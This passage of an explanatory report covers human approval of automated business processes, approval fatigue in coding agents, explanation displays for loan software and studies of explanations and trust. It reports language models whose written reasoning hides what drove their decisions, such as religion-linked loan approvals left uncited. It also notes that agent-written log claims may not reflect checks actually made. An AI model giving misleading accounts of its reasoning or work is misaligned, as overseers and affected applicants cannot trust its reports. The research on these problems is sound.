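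| Approval of each action | The software prepares each payment and waits for her to confirm | A short interruption per payment, plus delays when she is away | She has to stay alert through long runs of correct payments |
| Action with a right to undo | The software pays, and she can reverse the payment within a set time | None unless she steps in | She has to notice an error before the time runs out |
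| Action with later notice | The software pays and sends her a daily report | Reading the report and repairing errors | Low, but she may learn of an error after the money has gone |

Letting users undo an action or notifying them afterwards is compatible with end-to-end automation, because the process never waits for anyone. The other arrangements keep a person in the middle of the process. Waiting for an approval can also take longer than the approval itself. A clerk who approves payments once a day may spend only seconds on each, but some of them will go out a day late, and a similar delay put some Dutch accountants off using their robots.

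A company can combine these arrangements in one process. For example, software could read invoices without approval, pay regular suppliers but let the clerk undo those payments, and ask the clerk first only when a payment is going to a new bank account.

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this scale the degree of automation. It rises as software moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, or as it does more of the work at any of these stages. In pooled results from 18 experiments, more automation improved performance while it worked. People used to more automation did worse when it failed and they had to take over, and they also tended to be less aware of what was going on. The harm was most likely once software moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

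Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable. A company can partly address this by switching the software off for a morning and seeing whether its staff can still do the work.

### A small right to change the result

People are less reluctant to use a model when they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model made the same predictions, and participants knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to five dollars for accuracy. Most had to choose beforehand between the model's predictions and their own, but one group saw the model's predictions and could use them as they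 liked.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom participants needed.

| What participants could change if they chose the model | Share choosing it, first experiment | Share choosing it, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
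| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

Almost as many people chose the model when they could change its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could change them by up to 10, even though a change of 2 can hardly correct a forecast that is wrong by 17.5. On average, participants who chose the model changed its forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles changed them by 1.33.

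Participants who could make changes also produced more accurate forecasts than those who could not. Their accuracy was higher because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did, not because of their adjustments.

In these two experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences between the groups in participants' stated confidence in the model. Yet in the first experiment, giving participants control more than doubled their use of it. This weakens the argument that adoption depends on trust, although a confidence rating is not a full trust questionnaire.

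In a third experiment, participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, saw how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to think it forecast better than they did, and more likely to use it again. Limiting adjustments also led to better forecasts in the second round than allowing unlimited ones.

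A clerk can adjust a forecast slightly, but she must pay a 900-dollar invoice in full, so it is not obvious how to give her the same small freedom over payments. She might instead choose the payment date within a week, correct the cost centre or put a payment on hold. Nobody in these experiments had the right to undo an action that software had already taken, so the effect of that right on use is unknown. A token freedom would do harm if it persuaded people to use a model worse than their own judgement.

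### Asking before acting

Chatbots often give users control by asking for confirmation. *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task much like the travel request in the IBM prototype. Employed adults in Germany played an employee who needed to travel from Hamburg to Munich and asked a German-language chatbot to submit the request. For one group, the chatbot submitted it as soon as it had enough information, while for the other it first showed the details and waited for approval. Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot, their own autonomy, and the chatbot's transparency, ease of use and usefulness.

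The abstract gives 451 participants, but the analysis, discussion and conclusion use 462 (233 in the automatic group and 229 in the confirmation group). The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests also match 462, so 462 is the figure to use.

Asking for confirmation made no significant difference to any of the five ratings. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.213 for transparency and 1.000 for each of the others. A combined test of all five ratings found a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). Pillai's trace was 0.024, meaning that confirmation accounted for about 2.4 per cent of the variation in the weighted combination of ratings that best separated the groups. The combined test does not indicate the direction of the difference, so it does not show that people preferred being asked.

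Hennekeuser and colleagues cite a second combined test as support. But the result they report covers confirmation, age and gender together, so it cannot show that confirmation itself mattered. Age and gender had clearer effects on individual ratings. Younger participants found the chatbot more transparent and useful, and men found it more useful than women did.

The study probably had enough participants to detect a moderate effect on trust, but it could have missed a small one. Participants may also have had little reason to care about control, because the trip was fictional, a mistake would not have affected them, and they rated the chatbot after only one conversation, in which their request succeeded. Someone whose chatbot had once booked the wrong week might value the extra question more.

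The experiment also did not measure whether confirmation caught errors. Being asked to confirm can help an employee spot a wrong date, even if it doesn't change her opinion of the chatbot. Hennekeuser and colleagues suggest automatic action for routine, low-risk tasks and confirmation for risky ones such as money transfers. This advice is sensible, but they tested only one task and did not vary its risk.

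### Approving a plan, or checking along the way

Approving a plan interrupts the user less often than approving each action, but the user has to spot mistakes before they happen. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how well people do this. Its 248 online participants worked with an agent on six simulated tasks, including exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. Some could edit the plan before the agent started, some could check and correct each action as the agent worked, and others could do both or neither.

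The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those of 2026, so its error rates are outdated. The way people respond to a plausible plan has probably changed less.

Three of the six plans were flawless to begin with, and editing made all three worse on average. In the alarm task, 75 and 82 per cent of participants in the two editing groups ended with a correct result, compared with 95 and 89 per cent in the groups that could not edit. Editing helped in the currency task, where the plan had combined two transactions into one step and the agent always missed one of them. But only 10 to 13 per cent of participants who could edit that plan got a correct result.

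Letting users check the agent's actions significantly increased the share who got a correct result only in the trip task, where the agent tended to select an itinerary that did not match the request. About 23 per cent of users who could check its actions got a correct result, compared with 4 to 6 per cent of those who could not.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan, and counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half the answers in every group were calibrated, so editing did not make people better judges of the plan. The plan for booking a television repair was flawed, but at least 90 per cent of those who could not edit it trusted it. The plans were tidy, detailed and mostly relevant, which may have made their errors easy to miss.

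Editing plans also increased mental demand and frustration, and people who took part in a stage felt less confident about it. A manager's approval of a plan does not cover everything that follows from it. Of 717 tasks that had a flawless plan, 235 still ended in the wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

Users can also check an agent's work at intervals. If an agent makes a mistake at step 5 of a 30-step task and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo 26 steps. With a check after step 10, it would redo only six. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for scheduling checks, which weighs the time each check takes against the expected time spent finding an error, correcting it and redoing the work. In a test with 48 people who worked both ways, tasks took 13.54 per cent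 less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

These participants knew their job was to find and repair the agent's mistakes, so the time saved does not show how well people check when they are mostly doing other work. In an earlier study of eight people by Zhou and colleagues, one participant said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

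The right interval between checks also depends on how reliable the agent is. If each of 30 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, about 26 per cent of tasks will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰). At 0.1 per cent per step, it is about 3 per cent. A company that switches to a more reliable agent should space its checks further apart, or its staff will spend their time confirming correct work.

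### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best usage data come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

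Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start. Most of them also use the agent for programming and can often tell when code is going wrong. A buyer watching an agent work through a purchasing system may be less able to tell when to interrupt.

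By August, Anthropic had decided that asking users to approve each action was a poor safeguard. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. The company suspects that many users were approving by reflex, but the figure alone does not prove it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if that share were harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because a plan contains more to disagree with.

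Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The researchers replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk paying her employer's money, but 5 per cent is still very low for people who knew they were being evaluated.

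Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of them. The company has since made this check the default for most users. The agent carries out actions that pass and tries another approach when the check blocks one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic sells the product, so it had a commercial interest in this result, and the experiment did not measure how often the check blocks harmless actions. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

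Business software could divide the work in the same way. It could use fixed rules to compare each invoice with its order and the supplier's usual bank account, and show the clerk only the mismatches. She would have fewer invoices to approve and more reason to expect a problem in each.

### What an approval step is worth

Whether approvals pay for themselves depends on how many errors they catch. Suppose software processes 1,000 invoices and makes 20 errors, each costing 200 dollars. A clerk approves every invoice, at a total cost of 500 dollars in staff time. Then:

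Net gain = errors × share caught × cost per error − cost of approvals

If she catches 60 per cent of the errors, she prevents 12 of them and saves 2,400 dollars, a net gain of 1,900. If her attention fades and she catches 10 per cent, she saves 400 dollars and the company loses 100. The company breaks even when she catches 12.5 per cent. The numbers in this example are invented, but Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 per cent overall, barely above the break-even point. Late in a session they caught 5 per cent, which would mean a loss of 300 dollars in this example.

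The company could not see the difference in the approval rate. A clerk who caught all 20 errors and made none of her own would approve 98 per cent of the invoices, and one who never looked would approve 100 per cent. The company needs to know how many errors a clerk catches, which it can measure by planting known errors among the invoices, as Anthropic did with its commands.

The formula also assumes that the clerk never spoils a correct invoice, but participants who edited flawless plans spoiled some of them. If she wrongly changed 1 per cent of the 980 correct invoices, at 200 dollars per mistake, the loss would be 1,960 dollars, which would cancel the whole gain from catching 60 per cent of the errors.

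Asking the clerk to review fewer invoices may work better. Suppose a rule picks out 100 invoices that contain 10 of the 20 errors. Reviewing them costs 50 dollars, and if the clerk catches 60 per cent of those errors, she saves 1,200, for a net gain of 1,150. She would gain 1,900 by reviewing all 1,000 invoices if she stayed alert and kept catching 60 per cent of the errors. But the full review gains more than the shorter one only if she catches more than about 41 per cent of all the errors, which looks optimistic after she has seen several hundred correct invoices.

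Some errors do more harm than others. One payment of 200,000 dollars to a fraudster would outweigh everything in this example, so it makes sense to require approval for large payments to new accounts even if errors there are very rare. When an error does little harm and is easy to reverse, letting the clerk undo the action takes less of their time than requiring approval. When an error is trivial, a daily report is enough.

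A company can also make some actions easier to reverse. For example, it can hold payments in a queue until the end of the day, so that the clerk can cancel one before any money moves. This delays payments by a few hours, which suppliers will probably not notice.

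## Choosing what the system shows about its work

A clerk who can cancel a payment until the end of the day still has to know which payments to check again. The information she needs depends on her question. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for explaining automated business processes, lists questions that users might ask, such as why the process rejected a loan application, why it escalated a customer's request and why it may bypass manual review. A chart of the factors behind a rejection will not help someone who wants to know who allowed the software to skip a review.

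### One loan application, several displays

Suppose a bank's software reads each loan application, orders a credit report from an outside agency, and uses a statistical model to score the application from 0 to 1. It approves applications that score 0.50 or more and sends the rest to a loan officer to review. If the credit report takes more than 24 hours, the application also goes to a loan officer, with a provisional score based on the information the bank already has. One application arrives on Monday without a tax return. On Tuesday a loan officer finds it in her queue with a score of 0.35.

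An activity log is the simplest thing to show the user. The software adds a line, with the time and case number, whenever it starts, finishes or fails a step.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday 10:02 | Application received |
| Monday 10:03 | Credit report requested |
| Tuesday 10:03 | No credit report after 24 hours, case sent to manual review |
| Tuesday 10:04 | Provisional score calculated: 0.35 |

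A status display shows the latest state of the case, here "in manual review". Even that would help the users in Syed and Wynn's interviews who might see nothing from a robot for 24 hours. But neither the status nor the log shows how the model calculated 0.35.

A plan preview lists the software's planned steps before it carries them out. If the process is fixed, developers can generate the preview, including the 24-hour limit, from the process definition. An agent built on a language model writes its own plan and may fail to carry it out correctly, as often happened in the plan-editing experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju.

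A list of sources shows where each value came from. The software builds this list by storing a link to the document whenever it copies a figure. In this case, the income comes from a payslip, but the debts come from the applicant's own form because the credit report hasn't arrived yet. The officer would want to know that before relying on the score. The list does not show whether the software read the payslip correctly, and a language model may list documents that had no effect on its answer.

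Confidence is an estimate of how likely an output is to be right. The program that reads the payslip might give the income figure a confidence of 0.97 and a smudged employer's name 0.62. These numbers are useful only if they match results, so that about 90 per cent of values with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The bank can check this on a sample. It should also label the numbers clearly, because an officer could mistake the approval score for confidence. An approval score of 0.35 is the model's estimate for the loan, and does not mean the estimate is 35 per cent likely to be right.

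*Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a manifesto on running business processes with AI agents, suggests that an agent hand control back to a person when its confidence is too low. It also lists measuring an agent's uncertainty as an open research problem, so a bank should test a confidence display before using it to decide which cases people see.

### Attribution and counterfactuals

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. One common method, SHAP, starts from the model's average score and gives each input a contribution, so that the contributions add up to the score for this case:

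0.60 (average) + 0.10 (income) − 0.25 (debt ratio) − 0.10 (missing document) = 0.35

The debt ratio, the share of the applicant's income that goes on debt payments, lowered the score most. SHAP calculates an input's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without it, across many combinations of the other inputs. Another popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Both methods describe the model's behaviour, so a contribution of −0.25 does not show that high debt makes this applicant less likely to repay.

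A counterfactual gives a small change that would have led to a different result. Suppose the model adds up its inputs, and each percentage point on the debt ratio lowers the score by 0.01. The average applicant has a ratio of 30 per cent and this one has 55, which accounts for the −0.25. The application needs another 0.15 to reach 0.50, so it would pass with a debt ratio of 40 per cent or lower.

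In another counterfactual, the applicant supplies the tax return, which removes the 0.10 deduction, and the application passes with a debt ratio of 50 per cent. The bank has to choose which counterfactual to show, and the applicant will probably find the second easier to act on.

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared such displays using a model trained on loan records from a Dutch financial institution. The 179 participants judged four loan applications, two of which the model had predicted wrongly, before and after seeing a LIME attribution, an if-then rule or a counterfactual. Those who saw counterfactuals made on average 0.31 more correct decisions out of four afterwards (p = 0.002). The changes for attributions and rules were not significant.

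This is a reason to try counterfactuals, but it does not show that they are better than attribution. Attribution also raised correct decisions by about 0.2, and the tests compared each group with its own earlier decisions, not with the other groups. Most of the gain from counterfactuals came from participants who had been told that the model was only 63 per cent accurate. The researchers also made up some of the applicants' details, partly at random, so knowledge of real lending would have helped only a little.

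The experiment also gives reason for caution about headline accuracy figures. The model was 85 per cent accurate. Before seeing any explanation, participants who believed it was 96 per cent accurate averaged about 0.25 fewer correct decisions out of four than those who believed it was 63 per cent accurate.

### How the case reached the loan officer

The software sent the application to the officer because the credit report was late, before it had calculated a score. Attribution cannot show this because the delay is not one of the model's inputs. From the attribution, the officer could easily conclude that the low score had put the application in her queue.

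A process account shows where a case stands, how it got there and what should happen next. Here it might read: "This case is in manual review because the credit report is more than 24 hours late. The score is provisional. The next step is to contact the agency." The software can produce this by matching the log to the process definition, which contains the 24-hour rule.

Jan and colleagues show that attribution can also mislead when a model does use process steps as inputs. In their loan example, a model predicts whether the bank will approve an application, and LIME attributes a rejection to the application having been handled by a "skilled agent". Someone who knew the process would realise that large requests from borrowers with low credit scores are the most likely to go to a skilled agent, so the routing and the rejection have a common cause. LIME's explanation was misleading because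 many of its altered copies of the application described cases that could never occur. When Jan and colleagues restricted it to possible cases, the credit score became prominent in the explanation.

Jan and colleagues argue that business users need explanations in the terms of their own process because they are experts in their field but not in data science. The example supports this well, since a manager who believed the original explanation might stop sending applications to skilled agents, which would not improve the borrowers' credit scores. But it is a single constructed example, and the researchers did not test whether users understood the second explanation better or trusted it more.

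An explanation of what a process did often has to go back further than the latest step. *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems* proposes that software keep a record linking each decision to its earlier causes. In its example, a patient is waiting for surgery when a new lab result removes the need for the operation. Software that has recorded why the hospital scheduled the surgery can detect that the reason no longer holds.

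Even with a full record, identifying a cause can be difficult. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) describes cases of preemption, in which one cause takes effect before another can. The loan application is such a case. If the credit report had arrived on time and left the score unchanged, the application would still have gone to manual review, because 0.35 is below 0.50. A simple counterfactual would suggest that the delay made no difference, although the delay is what sent the case to the officer. She needs to know both that the delay caused this review and that getting the report faster would not have prevented it.

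Yaacov and colleagues instead calculate how responsible each event is for a prediction. An event that made the difference by itself gets a responsibility of 1. If two events occurred together and either would have been enough, each gets one half. On 22 datasets from real processes, their explanations were generally shorter and more stable than those from LIME and SHAP. They did not test whether people found these explanations easier to use.

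### Letting a language model write the explanation

Few loan officers want to read a process definition and a list of contributions, but a language model can turn them into a paragraph. Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, tested this with SAX4BPM, software that extracts up to three kinds of information from a company's records: the order of the steps, which steps affect the timing of others, and which features matter most to the outcome. The software gives this information to GPT-4 along with the user's question.

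The order of steps alone can be misleading. In a made-up parking process, the city issues a fine and then calls a tow truck, but the call does not depend on the fine. An explanation based only on the order might wrongly attribute a late truck to a delay in issuing the fine.

Fahland and colleagues recruited 50 people among graduate students, IBM Research staff and a Reddit survey forum, and analysed 47 responses. Each participant read GPT-4's explanations of late pizzas, slow parking fines and delayed loan offers. For each process, one group read an explanation that GPT-4 had written with an extra kind of information, and the other read one written without it. Participants also saw a correct explanation written by the researchers for comparison.

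They then rated GPT-4's explanations from 1 to 7. Perceived fidelity combined ratings of how complete and sound an explanation was and how well it gave the causes. Perceived interpretability combined ratings of how clear, compact and easy to understand it was.

| Process | Information added | Fidelity, without and with | Interpretability, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | Order of steps | 3.86, 4.44 | 4.16, 3.98 |
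| Parking fines | Causal dependencies | 3.23, 3.71 | 3.63, 2.56 |
| Loan approval | Causal dependencies | 3.62, 4.05 | 3.25, 3.31 |

Perceived fidelity was higher with the extra information in all three processes, but none of these differences was statistically significant by itself. The only significant difference was the fall of more than a point in interpretability for parking fines. The direction of this change is uncertain, because the paper's text and its table of conditions disagree about which group saw the extra information. The table is probably right, because it fits the paper's conclusions. If the text were right, the extra information would have made the parking explanation much easier to understand.

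Fahland and colleagues conclude that extra information can improve perceived fidelity but reduce interpretability, and that the gain depends on participants' trust in the language model and curiosity about the problem. They base this on a second analysis, which included trust and curiosity and had significant results for all three processes. However, the test appears to cover the extra information, trust and curiosity together. Trust was strongly related to the ratings, so it could have produced a significant result even if the extra information had no effect.

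A rough calculation from the paper's adjusted averages and standard errors puts the gain in fidelity at 2.0 times its standard error for pizzas, 1.9 times for loans and 1.1 times for parking fines. It would have to be slightly more than twice its standard error to be statistically significant, so the gain is plausible but unproven. Participants also used the same questionnaire to rate their trust, and a good explanation may have made them trust the language model more.

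A bank could still avoid the possible loss of clarity by showing a short explanation first and letting officers open the details. Fahland and colleagues suggest asking the language model for two or three sentences, but they did not test this. An officer also would not have the researchers' correct explanation beside her, as the participants did, so she would find it much harder to notice a mistake.

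### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. A clear, sensible explanation can still be unfaithful, and readers may not notice.

To illustrate how an agent could explain its decisions, Fettke and colleagues give a small example in *XABPs* in which a language-model agent evaluates a fictional supplier. The agent's instructions give price a weight of 30 per cent, timeline and compliance 25 per cent each, and reputation 20 per cent. The supplier scores 5 for price, 4 for timeline, 3 for compliance and 4 for reputation, so its total is 4.05, below the pass mark of 5. The agent's explanation looks rigorous and even names the analytical techniques it used, but it predicts that adding the missing compliance documents would raise the total to 6.3. That is impossible under the scoring rule, because even a perfect 10 for compliance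 would raise the total by only 1.75, to 5.80.

Anyone can check that arithmetic. When a language model reads an application and decides without such a rule, researchers instead change the application and see whether the decision changes. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* with seven language models and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They created pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion, and examined the models' written reasoning whenever the two decisions differed.

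Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, its explanation for rejecting the loan treated the applicant's debt ratio as decisive, but its explanation for approving it treated creditworthiness as more important. A loan officer would probably have found either explanation reasonable. Five of the seven models also favoured women without citing gender, mostly by about two percentage points.

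These effects are small. A language model also wrote the altered applications, so some pairs may have differed in more than the intended way. Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out many such pairs but acknowledge that some may remain. Even so, a bank could not have found this pattern by reading the explanations one at a time.

Researchers also put a hint in a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites other work that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that work tested only one type of hint. On the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unmentioned influences in a reasoning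 model as in a comparable ordinary model. Choosing a reasoning model therefore does not ensure faithful explanations.

Unfaithful explanations can still contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its answer to a similar question. Five language models made the predictions, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

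Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30. For the 18 models Mayne and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, which suggests that they contain some information about how the model decides. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. None of the predictors in these tests were human, and loan officers might do better or worse.

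A bank can run a similar test on its own system. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and checking whether its answer changes accordingly. The bank could take 50 rejections that the system attributed to debt, reduce the debt to an acceptable level and run the applications again. If most rejections stand, the explanations are wrong or incomplete. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers insert a mistake into the model's reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on that reasoning.

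Developers can also train a model to explain its own predictions. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) did this with a network that predicts the next step in a process. Its explanations were more faithful than those from methods applied after training, and its predictions were no less accurate. This approach may suit a bank that wants to forecast delays, but it does not solve the problem of explaining agents built on general-purpose language models.

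### Logs and generated explanations

Ordinary code can record a step as it happens, without asking a language model to describe it afterwards. In 2026, for example, when a safeguard in Anthropic's own apps flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the coding tool Claude Code recorded this switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task.

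Logs have gaps too, because they contain only what developers chose to record and cannot show why a language model selected one supplier over another. Developers should also be careful about letting an agent write its own log entries. An entry such as "Checked the supplier's references" is a claim the agent generated, not proof that it made the check. A record of the agent's request to the references database and the response it received is better evidence.

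Few people want to read a raw log, though auditors may need to. Fettke and colleagues suggest audit trails and records of which rules ran for auditors, step-by-step reasons for staff who handle cases, and simple explanations of the outcome for customers. A language model could write the short versions from the log and link each statement to its log entry, so that an officer can check anything that looks odd. *Agentic Business Process Management* warns that detailed explanations can reveal personal or commercially sensitive data, so the bank would still have to limit who sees what.

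### Matching the display to the question

| User's question | Display | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What has the software done, and is it still working? | Status and activity log | Why a model gave a particular score, and anything developers did not record |
| What will it do next? | Plan preview | Mistakes and changes that occur once the work starts |
| Where did this figure come from? | Sources used | Whether the software read the source correctly, and how much it affected the result |
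| Which values should I check first? | Confidence | The reason for the doubt, and errors the system makes with high confidence |
| What raised or lowered the score? | Feature attribution | Events outside the model, and whether a factor affects repayment in real life |
| What would have to change for the application to pass? | Counterfactual | Other changes that would also work, and causes that took effect before another could |
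| Why is this case in my queue, and what happens now? | Process account | How the model calculated the score |
| Can you explain this in a few sentences? | Explanation written by a language model | Possibly the real reason, unless the user can check each statement against a record |

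## Checking whether explanations raise trust

A loan officer can get a clear answer from a display and trust the software no more than before. She may trust it less, for example if the list of sources shows that the software took the applicant's debts from his own form. The IBM group cited no evidence that transparency raises trust, but other researchers have tested this many times. On average, explanations are associated with slightly higher trust, but some experiments found no increase and others found a decrease.

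### The average across 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for research from 2017 to 2024 and pooled the results of 90 studies. They focused on systems other than generative AI, so the pooled result may not apply to agents built on language models.

The pooled correlation between a system's explainability and users' trust was 0.196, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.194, a negligible difference. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.038). On the paper's own scale, correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 are weak, although its abstract describes this one as moderate.

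The narrow interval describes the average, and individual studies varied much more. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78 per cent, so about 78 per cent of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences and the rest is chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent lie between 0.01 and 0.38. A bank that adds explanations to its loan software could therefore see almost no relationship with trust, or one twice as strong as the average.

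Publication bias could have inflated the average, because positive results are easier to publish than null ones. Atf and Lewis checked for this with a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. If small studies with weak results are missing, the plot looks lopsided. Theirs looked symmetrical, but they judged it by eye and reported no formal test. They also kept only 90 of the 1,305 records they found, partly because many did not report the necessary statistics. In 30 of the 90 studies, researchers measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how these methods produced a correlation.

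### Perceived transparency and actual explanations

Even a strong correlation would not show that adding explanations makes people trust a system. People who already trust a system may describe it as clear. Users may also rate a reliable system highly for both trust and clarity without either causing the other. Researchers can rule out these possibilities by giving explanations to a random half of users. Atf and Lewis report one average for all their studies, without separating such experiments from surveys.

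This makes a large difference in an experiment in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 200 people online to judge, with advice from an AI, whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. A random half also saw a chart of how each feature of the car had affected the AI's answer. Afterwards, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI was.

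Trust in the AI's competence correlated at 0.774 with perceived transparency (60 per cent of the variation) and at 0.097 with actually receiving the charts (about 1 per cent). With 200 participants, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as that second one about one time in six. A developer relying on a survey of the same people could easily have expected the charts to have a far larger effect than they did.

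Matschak and colleagues argue that the charts affected trust indirectly. In their statistical model, the charts made the AI seem more transparent, and participants who saw it as more transparent tended to trust it more. But the experiment randomly assigned only the charts. The link between perceived transparency and trust is a correlation between two sets of ratings from one questionnaire, so it has the same problem as the surveys.

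### Experiments in which trust rose

The largest gain came from a small study of automated machine learning, software that builds and compares predictive models for data scientists. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) showed 20 students screenshots from an IBM product that had built models for approving loans. Each student reviewed a basic version and a version with one extra display, in random order. The extra display was either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software had constructed new variables from that data.

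Average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Three of the 20 students said they would use one of the models after seeing the basic version, but 16 said so after seeing the version with an extra display. Both versions described the same models and included the same accuracy figures, so the students learned nothing new about how well the models performed. They may have had good reason to be more confident if the charts showed that the data were sound, but Drozdal and colleagues did not test whether that confidence was justified.

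The students also ranked 27 kinds of information by their importance for trust. Measures of the models' performance came first, and knowing how the software constructed new variables came 25th. Yet the diagram of that process raised trust about as much as the data charts did, and nine of the ten students who saw it would have used a model. In this small group, students' opinions about what makes them trust a system were a poor guide to what did. Since every student saw both versions, some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

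In another experiment, the explanations helped people do the task. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (2025), Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues gave 213 people a simulated egg-cooking machine with six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude. An optimisation program recommended values that were slightly off, and participants had five attempts to correct them and produce a soft-boiled egg. They cooked three eggs without explanations and then three with them. The explanations, given as rules, a chart or a paragraph, showed which settings to leave alone and which to adjust.

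| Explanation | Trust total without | Trust total with |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Chart | 60.2 | 62.8 |
| Paragraph | 59.3 | 60.9 |

The gain in trust for rules was a little under half a standard deviation, and the three explanation formats did not differ significantly. Participants cooked 29 per cent of eggs perfectly without explanations and 54 per cent with explanations, so they had some reason to trust the system more.

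However, the eggs without explanations always came first. By the second half, participants had already practised on at least three eggs, and Chakraborty and colleagues had no group that cooked all six without explanations. Practice may have caused some of the improvement in both cooking and trust. A company that surveys its staff before and after adding explanations will have the same difficulty, because staff also get better at using the software with practice.

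### Trust through a feeling of understanding

Explanations may raise trust by making people feel they understand the system. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this with charts that explained seven AI models, including one for credit risk and one for faults in circuit boards. Each of the 128 participants rated every chart with and without a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The written explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

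The researchers then estimated how much of the gain in trust went together with the gain in understanding:

1. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points.
2. Each extra point of perceived understanding went with 0.682 points more trust.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.239, out of a total gain in trust of 0.255.

Perceived understanding therefore accounted for about 94 per cent of the gain in trust, and the remaining 0.016 was not statistically significant. This calculation cannot prove that perceived understanding increased trust, because the study randomised the order of the text but not participants' feeling of understanding. Participants rated understanding and trust with a single statement each, and someone in a generous mood would have rated both highly.

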